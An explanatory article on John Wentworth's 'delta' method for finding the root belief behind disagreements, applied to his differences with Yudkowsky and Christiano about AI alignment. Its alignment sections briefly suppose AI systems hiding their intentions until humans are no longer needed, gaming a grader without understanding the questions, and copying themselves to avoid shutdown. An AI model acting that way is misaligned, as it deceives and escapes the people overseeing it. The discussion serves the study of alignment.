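# John Wentworth's "Delta" Method for Locating Disagreements About AI Alignment

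## What a delta is and how one is found

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them want, even when the systems are far more capable than any person. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, how suddenly humans might lose control of AI, and which work is worth doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan 2021), is more hopeful and expects AI systems to do much of the safety work themselves. John Wentworth, who studies mathematically how minds divide the world into concepts, disagrees with both of them.

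Disagreements about AI alignment are hard to follow, even for people who read a lot of them. The arguments are spread across years of long posts and comment threads, each writer uses their own terms, and a dispute about one question often depends on a disagreement about a more basic one. For example, Wentworth and Christiano once argued at some length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are any good. Readers who didn't know what each of them thought the air conditioners were evidence of would not have understood why the question mattered to them.

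On 10 June 2024 Wentworth published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* followed on 12 June. Both short posts open with the same explanation of what a delta is. Wentworth traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether human concepts can be translated into an AI's own concepts, and his disagreement with Christiano to whether good work is easy to check.

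### One parameter, many disagreements

In the preamble, Wentworth pictures each person's model of the world as a running program. Learning that today is cloudy sets the program's "weather" variable, at that moment, to "cloudy". Suppose two people run the same program, except that one parameter is 5 for one of them and 0.3 for the other. That single difference may change many of the variables the programs compute, so the two people will hold different beliefs about all sorts of things. If they want to discuss those beliefs, Wentworth thinks the obvious thing to do is find the parameter.

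Wentworth defines a delta as "one or a few relatively 'small'/local differences in belief" that, when propagated through two models, account for most of the differences between them. Propagating a change means altering one belief and working out everything else that has to change as a result.

Wentworth doesn't say what the parameter represents, so suppose it is the number of new customers that each customer of a climbing gym recruits. Ada and Ben are about to open the gym with 100 customers already signed up. Ada thinks each customer will recruit 5 new ones, and Ben thinks each will recruit 0.3. Both expect newcomers to recruit at the same rate as the original customers, so round *n* brings in 100 × *r*ⁿ newcomers, where *r* is the rate. Ada therefore expects 500, 2,500 and 12,500 newcomers in the first three rounds, while Ben expects 30, 9 and 2.7.

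Ada therefore wants to hire instructors, lease a warehouse and borrow money for both. Ben thinks that one instructor will do, that the present room is already a little large, and that a loan would ruin them. Ada would agree with him on all of this if she used his figure. But they could argue about the lease for a whole evening, and about the loan for another, without mentioning recruitment. An onlooker would think they disagreed about property, staffing and finance, and perhaps about how cautious a person ought to be.

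So "small" in the definition has to mean local, since 5 is nearly seventeen times 0.3 and the gap between the forecasts grows with every round. By the third, Ada's forecast is more than 4,600 times Ben's. The two figures also fall on opposite sides of 1, the rate above which each round is bigger than the last and below which recruitment dies out. If Ada had said 5 and Ben had said 4, they would still have disagreed about numbers, but both would have been looking at warehouses.

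### Setting a value by hand

In one sentence of the preamble, Wentworth gives a second description for readers who know the work of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. A delta is one or a few do() operations that suffice to make one person's model basically match another's. This description settles what should happen to the beliefs underlying the one being changed, which the program description leaves open.

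In a causal model, each variable depends on the variables that cause it. Learning a variable's value as evidence shifts beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. Setting the value with do() instead removes the variable's dependence on its causes, so only its effects change.

Suppose Ada's model has a cause behind the recruitment rate: whether the gym is any good. She is 90% sure that it is. She thinks a good gym has only a 5% chance of a low recruitment rate, and a bad gym an 80% chance. If a trustworthy survey now told her that the rate was low, she would have to think again about the gym itself. The probability of a good gym with a low rate is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, that of a bad gym with a low rate is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and so her confidence that the gym is good would fall to 0.045 / 0.125, or 36%. She would start to expect complaints and cancelled memberships. In Pearl's notation:

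P(good | low rate) = 0.36, but P(good | do(low rate)) = 0.90.

With do(), Ada sets the rate to the low value instead of learning it from the survey. Her opinion of the gym therefore stays the same, and she changes only her beliefs about what follows from the rate: newcomers, staff, premises and the loan.

This is the right operation for finding a delta because Ada is trying to arrive at Ben's model, and Ben also thinks the gym is good. He just doesn't think people talk much about their gyms. If Ada treated his figure as evidence about the gym, she would end up with a low opinion of it, which Ben doesn't share, and her model would match his less closely.

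A drawback of a delta is that it doesn't explain why the other person holds the belief. Overwriting a value skips the evidence or habit of reasoning that produced it, and that habit has presumably produced other beliefs too. For this reason, one commenter on the Yudkowsky post was surprised that a single difference could account for the whole disagreement. If the two men had reasoned or weighed some evidence differently, the commenter would have expected this to cause other disagreements, probably harder to pin down.

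### The procedure

Wentworth doesn't set out a recipe, but the two posts go through the same moves in the same order:

1. Guess which belief differs, looking for one that many other beliefs depend on.
2. In your own model, set that belief to the other person's value and leave the rest alone.
3. Propagate the change.
4. Compare the result with the views the other person has actually stated.
5. Note which disagreements remain.

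The posts mostly present finished guesses, so readers have to infer how Wentworth arrived at them. When a reader of the Christiano post asked whether writing these comparisons was changing his own positions, Wentworth answered that it mostly wasn't, since he had been aware of both deltas for at least a couple of years. The gym example suggests that one way to find a delta is by tracing several seemingly unrelated disagreements back to something they all depend on. The lease, the loan and the instructors all depend on the number of newcomers, which depends on the recruitment rate.

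One person does steps two and three in their own head and in their own terms. Wentworth says in both posts that he is not attempting an Intellectual Turing Test, which would mean stating the other person's view so well that their allies took him for one of them. He keeps his "own usual frames". This makes the exercise much easier, since Ada can run her own forecast with Ben's number in it without learning to talk like Ben, but Ben may not recognise the result.

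The comparison in step four is the most important part of the method, and it is easy to do badly. Suppose Ben agrees with Ada that each customer recruits 5 others, but believes that only 142 people in town would ever join a climbing gym. Ada, not knowing this, tries a rate of 0.3 and gets a total after three rounds of 100 + 30 + 9 + 2.7, or about 142. This matches Ben's number, so she might wrongly conclude that she has found the delta. But Ben expects 42 newcomers at once and then none, and he would support opening a second gym in the next town, while someone who believed the rate was 0.3 would not. To catch the mistake, Ada has to compare more than one forecast, preferably including some that she didn't have in mind when she made her guess.

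Wentworth reports that, as far as he can tell, his models "basically" look like Yudkowsky's and "mostly" look like Christiano's once he makes the relevant change. He judges the match himself, based on his own knowledge of what the two men think, and his knowledge of Christiano's views may have been out of date. A commenter pointed out that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government, so his writings lagged well behind his current beliefs.

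The posts contain little detail on step five. In both, Wentworth says that the delta accounts for most of the differences he knows of, but he doesn't list the others or say how he counted. The commenter who doubted that one difference could be everything asked what still differs between Yudkowsky's model and Wentworth's once the delta is applied to Wentworth's.

A delta that affects many subjects can still take a lot of work to test. A reader of the Christiano post noticed that the delta there affected consumer goods, markets and large organisations as well as AI. The reader thought this should make it easy to test, and asked for more questions on which Wentworth and Christiano would give different answers today. Wentworth agreed that his side was very testable but thought the tests would take a lot of work, because his view makes weak claims about many things and an easy test needs a precise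 claim about one. Ada and Ben's delta is easier to test, since they can count who turns up next month.

### When the two programs are not alike

The procedure assumes that the two models are nearly the same apart from the delta. The gym example is constructed so that this is true, but with two real people it is a guess that could be wrong in several ways.

The simplest is that the other person's model has no such parameter. Imagine a third partner, Carla, who forecasts membership by looking at how other gyms in the region have grown and extending the trend. Ada can't set her recruitment rate to Carla's value because Carla doesn't have one. She can look for a rate that reproduces Carla's forecast for next spring, but that rate will describe only Ada's program, and it may no longer match Carla's forecast by the summer.

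A similar issue came up in the comments on the Yudkowsky post. The belief that Wentworth changes there is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds, including AIs, will converge on largely the same high-level concepts that humans use. One commenter replied that their own reasoning didn't rely on this hypothesis, and that they weren't sure what it would mean for it to be true or false. Like Carla, they extrapolated from what AI systems had done so far, and so expected them to behave acceptably in new situations. Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky's side didn't reason in terms of the hypothesis either. On this reading, Wentworth describes the disagreement in terms of the hypothesis because it is central to his own thinking, while people at MIRI would describe the same disagreement without it. If that is right, Wentworth may have found a change to his own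 model that reproduces Yudkowsky's answers without finding where the two of them actually disagree.

Another problem is that the single parameter may be many parameters. A reader of the Christiano post thought its two sides seemed to be near the ends of a gradient, and doubted that one position would hold for every type of problem. Similarly, climbers in their twenties might recruit five friends each, while climbers in their fifties recruit hardly anyone. Ada and Ben would then each be right about some climbers, and arguing over a single figure would hide the difference between age groups.

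### Reception and sequels

The first post had 279 points (LessWrong's weighted count of readers' votes) and 107 comments by June 2026. Yudkowsky replied to it, but Christiano did not reply to the second. The site's moderators curated both posts, which means they selected them for wider attention. The moderator who curated the first found it more interesting than the second because Wentworth and Yudkowsky normally seemed to be "roughly on the same page".

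Curating the second post was more contentious. The moderator praised its simplicity, saying it reduced much of a large and tangled disagreement to one difference. A critic replied that simplicity is no virtue "when the issue is complex and you fail to actually simplify it", and that the claim was too vague to learn from. The moderator partly conceded, saying it might have been a mistake to curate so loose a pointer, but still gave at least a 35% chance that the post would look pretty good in five years, provided everyone was still alive and the public understood Christiano's views much better.

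LessWrong holds a yearly review in which readers reassess older posts. Its listing for 2024 shows no formal review of the Yudkowsky post, but the yearly review did prompt new comments on it. One reader left a comment as a review, repeating their remark under the Christiano post that the format had helped them understand both men better, at least if Wentworth had summarised Christiano well. After a moderator expressed interest, Wentworth also wrote a substantive answer to Yudkowsky's comment, a year and a half late.

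In the first post, Wentworth offered to turn the idea into a series and invited suggestions. He had already written the Christiano comparison. Readers asked for Chris Olah, known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, the theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, and Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive AI. Someone also proposed the AI Optimists, a loose group who think alignment is much easier than Yudkowsky believes. A member of the group's chat server objected that people there disagreed with each other too much for a delta with the whole group to be meaningful. The member instead suggested Alex Turner, who had once expected AI to kill everyone by default but no longer did.

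None of these seems to have appeared. As of late 2026, the series still seems to consist of the two posts from June 2024, and nobody else appears to have published a full comparison of the same kind. The other deltas are brief ones in the comments. One reader of the Yudkowsky post described their own biggest delta with Wentworth in a few paragraphs. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Wentworth sketched another in a couple of sentences. He differs from many people, including the AI Optimist Quintin Pope, over whether machine-learning training can reliably point an AI in the direction its builders intend. Wentworth doesn't expect that it can, and he wrote that this is why he is nowhere near as optimistic as Pope.

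## How a delta differs from a crux and a double crux

Wentworth opened the two posts' shared preamble, "Delta vs Crux", by saying that he doesn't natively think in terms of cruxes. He didn't explain what a crux is, presumably because many LessWrong readers already knew the word from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

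If changing your mind about one belief would change your mind about another, the first belief is a crux for the second. Suppose your only reason for thinking schools should require uniforms is that you believe uniforms reduce bullying. If a study convinced you that they don't, you would stop supporting the requirement, so your belief that uniforms reduce bullying is a crux.

A double crux is a crux that two people share. Suppose they disagree about a statement A. In CFAR's definition, a statement B is a double crux if they also disagree about B, the person who believes A would stop believing it if they learned that B was false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if they learned that B was true. Both of them then accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien counts agreement on these if-then statements as success even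 if the two people still disagree about A.

CFAR taught the search for a double crux as five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Define the terms and find a specific case. Whether you should have said hello to Steve yesterday is easier to discuss than whether you should be more outgoing.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and compare lists, or the two can search aloud by saying what would change their minds.
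4. Imagine B settled each way, and check that your opinion of A really would change.
5. Repeat. B is often still too vague to check, and may have a crux of its own.

One reader objected that if B implies A and not-B implies not-A, the two statements are logically equivalent, so B can't explain anything. But the implications hold only given everything else the two people believe, and B should be easier to check than A. For example, if A is "schools should have uniforms" and B is "uniforms reduce bullying," researchers can check B by counting bullying incidents in schools with and without uniforms, while A can't be settled by observation alone.

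A more serious criticism, made in a LessWrong post, was that double cruxes are rare. The critic thought that on questions where reasonable people differ, such as whether God exists, opinions usually rest on many moderately important considerations. An atheist who stopped seeing suffering as evidence against God would probably still be an atheist. CFAR's essay allows for such cases. Someone might have perhaps eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. None of the eight is a crux, because the person would still hold the belief after losing any one of them.

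The critic preferred the way good philosophers argue. Each person offers their strongest considerations, and the two discuss them starting with those that might shift either person's confidence the most, moving on when a topic stops being productive. The critic also suspected that the benefits of double crux came mostly from habits it presupposes, such as good faith and a willingness to be wrong.

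A CFAR instructor replied that CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at workshops, and that some had been surprised by how often they found a double crux. The critic wasn't persuaded, because the participants had chosen to attend, some had paid thousands, and alternative medicine also has many satisfied customers.

Another teacher of the technique agreed with much of the criticism, but pointed out that many considerations can depend on a single assumption. You may have dozens of reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. If you found out you were on the moon, all of them would stop mattering at once. Two people who disagree about such an assumption may accept the same evidence and differ only about which of it is relevant. The assumption is hard to notice because each of them takes it for granted. This is close to what Wentworth means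 by a delta.

### Ten servers

Suppose Dana and Eli run a small software company and disagree about whether to lease a machine room. Dana thinks they will need ten servers, while Eli thinks they will need only two, which would fit in the office cupboard. Both would lease the room if they needed ten servers, and neither would if they needed two, so "we will need ten servers" is a double crux for the lease.

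They also disagree about whether to hire night-time support staff, translate the product into German and raise more money. All these disagreements arise because Dana expects 50,000 users next year and Eli expects 10,000. At 5,000 users per server, Dana's forecast requires ten servers and Eli's requires two. If Eli changes only the number of servers in his model, he will sign the lease but still see no reason to hire anybody, because the number of servers doesn't affect how many users need support. If he instead changes the number of users to 50,000, he will agree with Dana about the lease and the other three decisions.

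The number of users is therefore the delta, while the number of servers is only a crux for the lease. A crux is specific to one conclusion, so a belief that settles one argument may not matter in the next. A delta has to account for most of the differences between two whole models.

A crux can also lie far downstream of the source of a disagreement, as the number of servers does here, whereas a delta is supposed to be the source. The difference is smaller in conversation. In CFAR's test, you consider what you would think if B *turned out* to be true, which treats B as evidence, unlike the do() operation that defines a delta. If a consultant convinced Eli that they would need ten servers, he might infer that more users were coming and agree to the support staff as well. Or he might decide that the software was inefficient, sign the lease, and go on disagreeing about everything else. If Dana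 and Eli repeated the double crux steps by asking why they would need ten servers, they would probably arrive at the number of users.

Double crux requires a conversation between the two people who disagree. Sabien argues that people waste much of their effort in an argument guessing at the structure of the other side's beliefs, when each person could describe their own. Wentworth's method consists largely of this kind of guessing, but one person can do it from another's writings, which is useful when the other person is busy or has stopped discussing the subject in public. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI risk, also starts from public statements. It takes opposing views from the Lex Fridman podcast and sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, though the guests can't object to the sorting.

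### Deltas that work in one direction

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* ends its definition of a delta with "or vice versa", so the change can be made in either person's model. The "or" matters because a change that works in one direction may not work in the other.

Suppose Eli also thinks that renting servers from a cloud provider is cheaper than owning them, however many the company needs, and Dana thinks the opposite. They agree that the lease makes sense only if the company will have many users *and* owning servers is cheaper.

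| | Many users? | Owning cheaper? | Sign the lease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana with Eli's number of users | No | Yes | No |
| Eli | No | No | No |
| Eli with Dana's number of users | Yes | No | No |

If Dana adopts Eli's forecast, she agrees with him about the lease, but if Eli adopts hers, he still won't sign. The number of users is now a one-way delta, because changing it in Dana's model gives Eli's views, while the reverse change in Eli's model doesn't give Dana's. It is also a crux about the lease for Dana but not for Eli.

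This could cause trouble if they paid for a market study, because Dana would expect it to settle the argument. A prediction of 10,000 users would settle it, but if the study predicted 50,000, Eli would still refuse to sign. Dana might well think he was being stubborn, because she had correctly identified what would change her own mind and assumed that it would change his.

One-way deltas are likely whenever a conclusion depends on several conditions. Someone who thinks all of them hold can change their mind by giving up one, while someone who thinks several fail would have to be corrected on each of those. Judging by Yudkowsky's reply, Wentworth's delta with him seems to be one-way. The critic of double crux had a similar asymmetry in a bet with another researcher about whether MIRI was doing good research. The critic expected that losing would make them think much better of MIRI, but didn't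 see why losing should make the other researcher think much worse of it.

A one-way delta is hard for one person to detect. Dana can put Eli's number into her own model and see what follows. But she can't tell what her number would do in his model without knowing his views on cloud providers, which have never come up because he expects so few users.

### The Intellectual Turing Test

An Intellectual Turing Test requires stating a view as its holders would, which takes a different kind of knowledge from finding a delta. Eli could argue for the lease exactly as Dana would without noticing that the whole case depends on the number of users. Or he might notice this and still describe her position in a way she would reject.

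One reader of the Christiano post found deltas less demanding than double crux or the Turing test. Double crux seemed like a lot to ask because two people have to find a change that would shift both their views, and the Turing test seemed to require people to put aside too much of who they are and what they think. With a delta, the reader thought, you can keep your own view as the reference point. But this also removes a check, since Wentworth could finish both posts without asking anyone, while double crux and the Turing test succeed only if the other person agrees to something.

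Wentworth knew both deltas long before he wrote about them, so the posts are better evidence that a delta can explain a disagreement you already understand than that looking for a delta will help you understand a disagreement. A stronger test would be for two people puzzled by their disagreement to look for a delta, then see whether it predicts their answers to questions neither has considered.

### Measuring cruxes in the AI risk debate

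Nobody seems to have run that test on deltas, but the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure cruxes. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in one-to-one video calls, and worked with the study's researchers to produce about 250 possible cruxes. The study's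 researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions for quick answers, and chose four for longer study.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Small changes of mind may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

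Rosenberg and colleagues use "crux" in a different sense from CFAR. They measure how far someone should expect their forecast to move on learning whether an event happened, given how likely the event is. For example, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). By the study's measure, learning whether this event happened would be only 5–10% as informative as learning from an oracle whether AI causes the catastrophe.

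In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the best crux for bringing sceptics and concerned participants together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

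This is so small partly because a sceptic whose probability is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The two sides also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. This fits the critic's view that one person's crux is often not the other's.

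Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. This resembled a group Intellectual Turing Test, except that the researchers judged the match. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

The study did find broader differences that might be deltas. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force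 shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

A belief about how fast the world changes could affect many forecasts at once, and so account for more of the gap than any single event before 2030. We can't tell from the study whether it does, because participants didn't swap such beliefs and work out the consequences, and they gave no forecasts for several cruxes turning out a certain way together.

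The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) is a partial follow-up, covering the 2022 forecasting tournament from which the sceptics came. It reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. But across all the resolved questions, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions resolve in 2030.

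## The delta with Yudkowsky: can human concepts be translated into an AI's?

Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and so doesn't expect AIs to converge on human concepts. Two years earlier, in a podcast interview with Filan (2022), Wentworth had explained his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions.

### Ontologies and natural abstractions

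An ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to represent the world. Eighteenth-century doctors' ontology included dropsy, a disease that made people swell with fluid. Modern doctors see the same swelling but attribute it to the heart, the kidneys or the liver. Suppose a modern doctor tries to follow an old instruction to give foxglove to patients with dropsy. Foxglove contains a drug that can help a failing heart, but it is more likely to poison someone whose kidneys are failing. The instruction doesn't settle whether to treat a patient with kidney failure, because its author didn't have separate concepts for the different causes of swelling. Our instructions to a superhuman AI might leave similar questions open, because the AI could make distinctions we have no concepts for.

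Different minds might share concepts because the same concepts are useful for prediction. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was unpersuaded by Wentworth's technical work on the subject, illustrated this with a box of gas. If you measure the particles as well as you can and try to predict one particle's velocity after a long time, your measurement errors grow with every collision until the measurements are almost useless for predicting it. But the total energy of an isolated gas stays the same, so you can still predict how fast its particles are likely to be moving. Any mind that has to predict the gas from imperfect measurements therefore has a reason to keep track of something like temperature.

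The hypothesis extends this to concepts such as trees and people. When a reader asked which possible universes it would hold in, Wentworth guessed that it mainly required locality, meaning that things directly affect only what is near them in space and time. Another reader thought conservation laws would matter too. If objects could vanish without a trace, whatever reached you would be a less reliable guide to what had happened elsewhere.

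As evidence that Yudkowsky disagrees, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. In it, he calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model, probably wouldn't translate well into human thinking even if we could see past the numbers that encode them.

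### What follows if translation fails

Wentworth thinks that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in a world where natural abstraction basically fails. He starts by assuming that people will build superhuman agents that pursue goals, and that humanity will have almost no bargaining power against them. For simplicity, he also assumes that no "faithful and robust" translation of human concepts into the AI's ontology exists. Roughly, a faithful translation picks out the same things as the human concept, and a robust one keeps doing so when circumstances change.

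It would then be impossible to give the AI human values, because it couldn't represent them. Getting it to follow instructions would also fail, because the meanings of our words would have no reliable counterpart in the AI. So would corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction, unless the concept is so natural that even a very alien AI would have it. Wentworth describes this as one of Yudkowsky's hopes. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, could find at best weak correlations that break down in new situations, and better tools wouldn't solve the problem.

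Even an AI that cared about keeping humans around might get rid of us. It would care about its own concept of "human", and could replace us with something that fit this concept and used fewer resources. One reader wasn't sure such a future would be worthless. The reader thought that a person's mind running on a computer would also differ from a biological human in many ways, but might still be human in the ways that matter.

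Wentworth expects none of this to improve with time, because more powerful AIs would have even more alien ontologies. We would die when one of them changed the world enough for the translation to break down. The AIs would also know that their goals would diverge from ours, and so have an incentive to hide their intentions until they no longer needed us. Wentworth adds that Yudkowsky expects some easier problem to kill us first.

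Wentworth acknowledges that assuming no translation exists is an oversimplification. If natural abstraction failed, he would expect a translation to exist but to be very long in the AI's internal language, so instilling it would take great precision. For example, if training got each part of a translation right with probability 99.99%, independently of the others, and every part mattered, a 20-part translation would come out right 99.8% of the time, but a 20,000-part one only about 14% of the time.

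If the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have reasonably short and reliable translations, and all these approaches to safety become possible again. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

One reader didn't see what ontology had to do with the problem. The reader argued that language models can already discuss human ideas and a smarter system should be able to map its concepts onto ours, so the question seemed to be whether it would want to. Wentworth replied with a toy example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, in the sense that it simulates the fields they are made of, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. To give this AI a goal that involved people, you would have to specify them in terms of quantum fields.

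The reader assumed that the AI would have to adopt human concepts to talk to us, much as physics graduates can ignore relativity when they answer a mechanics question. Wentworth thought it wouldn't have to, because it could simulate what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, then choose the sound that would best achieve its goals. In an exam, it could predict which answers the grader would mark correct without considering what the questions meant.

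Wentworth argued that the difference matters even if the AI acts just as well as one that understood us, because the AI's goal is also expressed in its own ontology. Suppose you tell it to optimise a company in a way you would accept after a lot of deliberation. Its notions of "company" and "accept" may match yours in familiar situations but differ in unfamiliar ones.

Another commenter explained how this could happen. Suppose training rewards an AI for matching a philosopher's judgements. The AI might learn to predict what the philosopher thinks, or to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room. Both methods earn the same reward during training. Once the philosopher leaves, an AI that learned the second method would be predicting the sound waves in an empty room.

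A commenter with a background in machine learning found this far-fetched. They argued that training on huge amounts of human language should give an AI a strong incentive to learn a good translation between its concepts and ours. The failure also seemed to them to require knowing the physical state of the world in absurd detail, which is different from having alien concepts. And if a system got worse after training, its owners would lose money and try to fix it. Wentworth had suggested that the translation might not fit inside the AI, but the commenter objected that an AI that routinely simulates philosophers in quantum fields clearly has room for one. That seems right, but someone would still have to point the AI to the correct part of the simulation. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate, and told the commenter that his median model agreed with theirs.

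### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied a day after the post appeared. He expected more overlap between human and AI concepts than item 33 suggests, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and the least for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Yudkowsky considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective, so the concepts that matter most for safety would be among the hardest to translate.

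It isn't obvious which concepts are reflective. One commenter listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't, but another pointed out that a priest and a lawyer may disagree about whether a couple was ever married. Another reader asked whether two humans would have the same problem with each other. Someone replied that human brains share an architecture, so they differ less. The reader then asked how much difference is too much.

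A concept that depends on human internals may also be a fact about the AI's environment. One commenter expected AIs that predict people to represent human values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The commenter saw no reason to think the AI would share those values, but thought researchers might be able to read those values out of the AI and use them.

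A later commenter compared item 33 with this reply and found the difference stark. Yudkowsky has said he is "not particularly happy" with the 2022 list, so it may be poor evidence of his considered view. A former MIRI researcher also remembered Yudkowsky as the more optimistic of the two about translating concepts. Yudkowsky had thought that AI developers would probably solve the problem along the way, since the concept of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. His optimism may not have extended to concepts like kindness.

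Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if a short translation exists, and he guessed that more of the disagreement lay here. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect machine-learning training to do it either. He hopes to use other ways of setting an AI's goal, though he can't be specific until he knows what the next kind of AI will look like. One example he gave is "retargeting the search". If an AI contains a general process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, researchers might locate it and point it at a goal they choose. They would first have to find that goal among the AI's own concepts, so this approach depends on translation.

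So Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree about current training methods, but they may still disagree about whether anyone will find a better one in time. Simon Skade, who described his views as close to Yudkowsky's, thought that natural abstractions very likely exist in some sense. But he expected an AI to be, by default, a mess of patched-together optimisation patterns, with no single search process to retarget. Even if researchers identified its concepts, he thought they would still have to learn how it combines them into possible states of the world before they could specify a goal.

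The commenter who doubted that Yudkowsky's side reasons in terms of the natural abstraction hypothesis distinguished a mind's model of the world from its other parts, such as planning and motivation. They thought MIRI's talk of alien minds was mostly about these other parts. They also thought people at MIRI would put the chance of doom at 90% or more even if the hypothesis were true, because they would expect AI companies to kill everyone before anyone worked out how to use it.

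When Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky a year and a half later, he agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way humans do. He didn't think this mattered much, because the first things he wants from a strong AI look like hard science and engineering, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts. He was more interested in a new disagreement about corrigibility. Yudkowsky approaches the concept by imagining an AI that knows it is prone to error and asking how it would want an AI it built to behave. That definition is very reflective, but Wentworth thought it might be possible to describe the resulting behaviour without it. He suggested that the behaviour might match how agents treat instrumental goals, which they pursue only as a means to something else. For instance, someone who wants eggs to bake a cake won't wreck the kitchen to get them.

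### Two beliefs that lead to the same forecast

Suppose that *t* is the chance that translation works, and *s* is the chance that things go well if it does. If translation fails, let the chance of a good outcome be 1%. Then:

P(good outcome) = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × 0.01

The numbers below are invented, although *t* = 0.85 is consistent with the 10–20% chance Wentworth gives Yudkowsky of being right. The first row represents Wentworth.

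| Translation works (*t*) | Success if it works (*s*) | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.6 | 51% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |

When Wentworth set *t* to roughly zero, his forecast fell to about 1%, and he recognised this as Yudkowsky's conclusion. But he would have reached the same conclusion by leaving *t* unchanged and setting *s* to 0.01, so matching someone's conclusion doesn't show which of their beliefs differs from yours.

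The two cases call for different arguments. If Yudkowsky's *s* is 0.01, raising his *t* from 0 to 0.85 barely changes his chance of a good outcome, and Wentworth has found only a one-way delta. The commenter's slightly less extreme figure of 90% doom makes *s* at most 0.1, so with *t* at 0.85 the chance of a good outcome would be at most about 9%, still far below 51%.

To tell the beliefs apart, you could ask Yudkowsky how likely a good outcome would be if human concepts did translate well. His reply comes closest to answering this, and it suggests that a low *s* accounts for much of his pessimism. But he didn't give a number, and he also has doubts about translating the concepts that matter most.

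### Evidence about translation

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI studied Claude Sonnet and GPT-4 with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's activity into many separate features. Most of the features looked like ordinary human concepts, and the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was related to those for Alcatraz, San Francisco and other bridges. One commenter on Wentworth's post considered the results "pretty conclusive evidence" against Yudkowsky's view.

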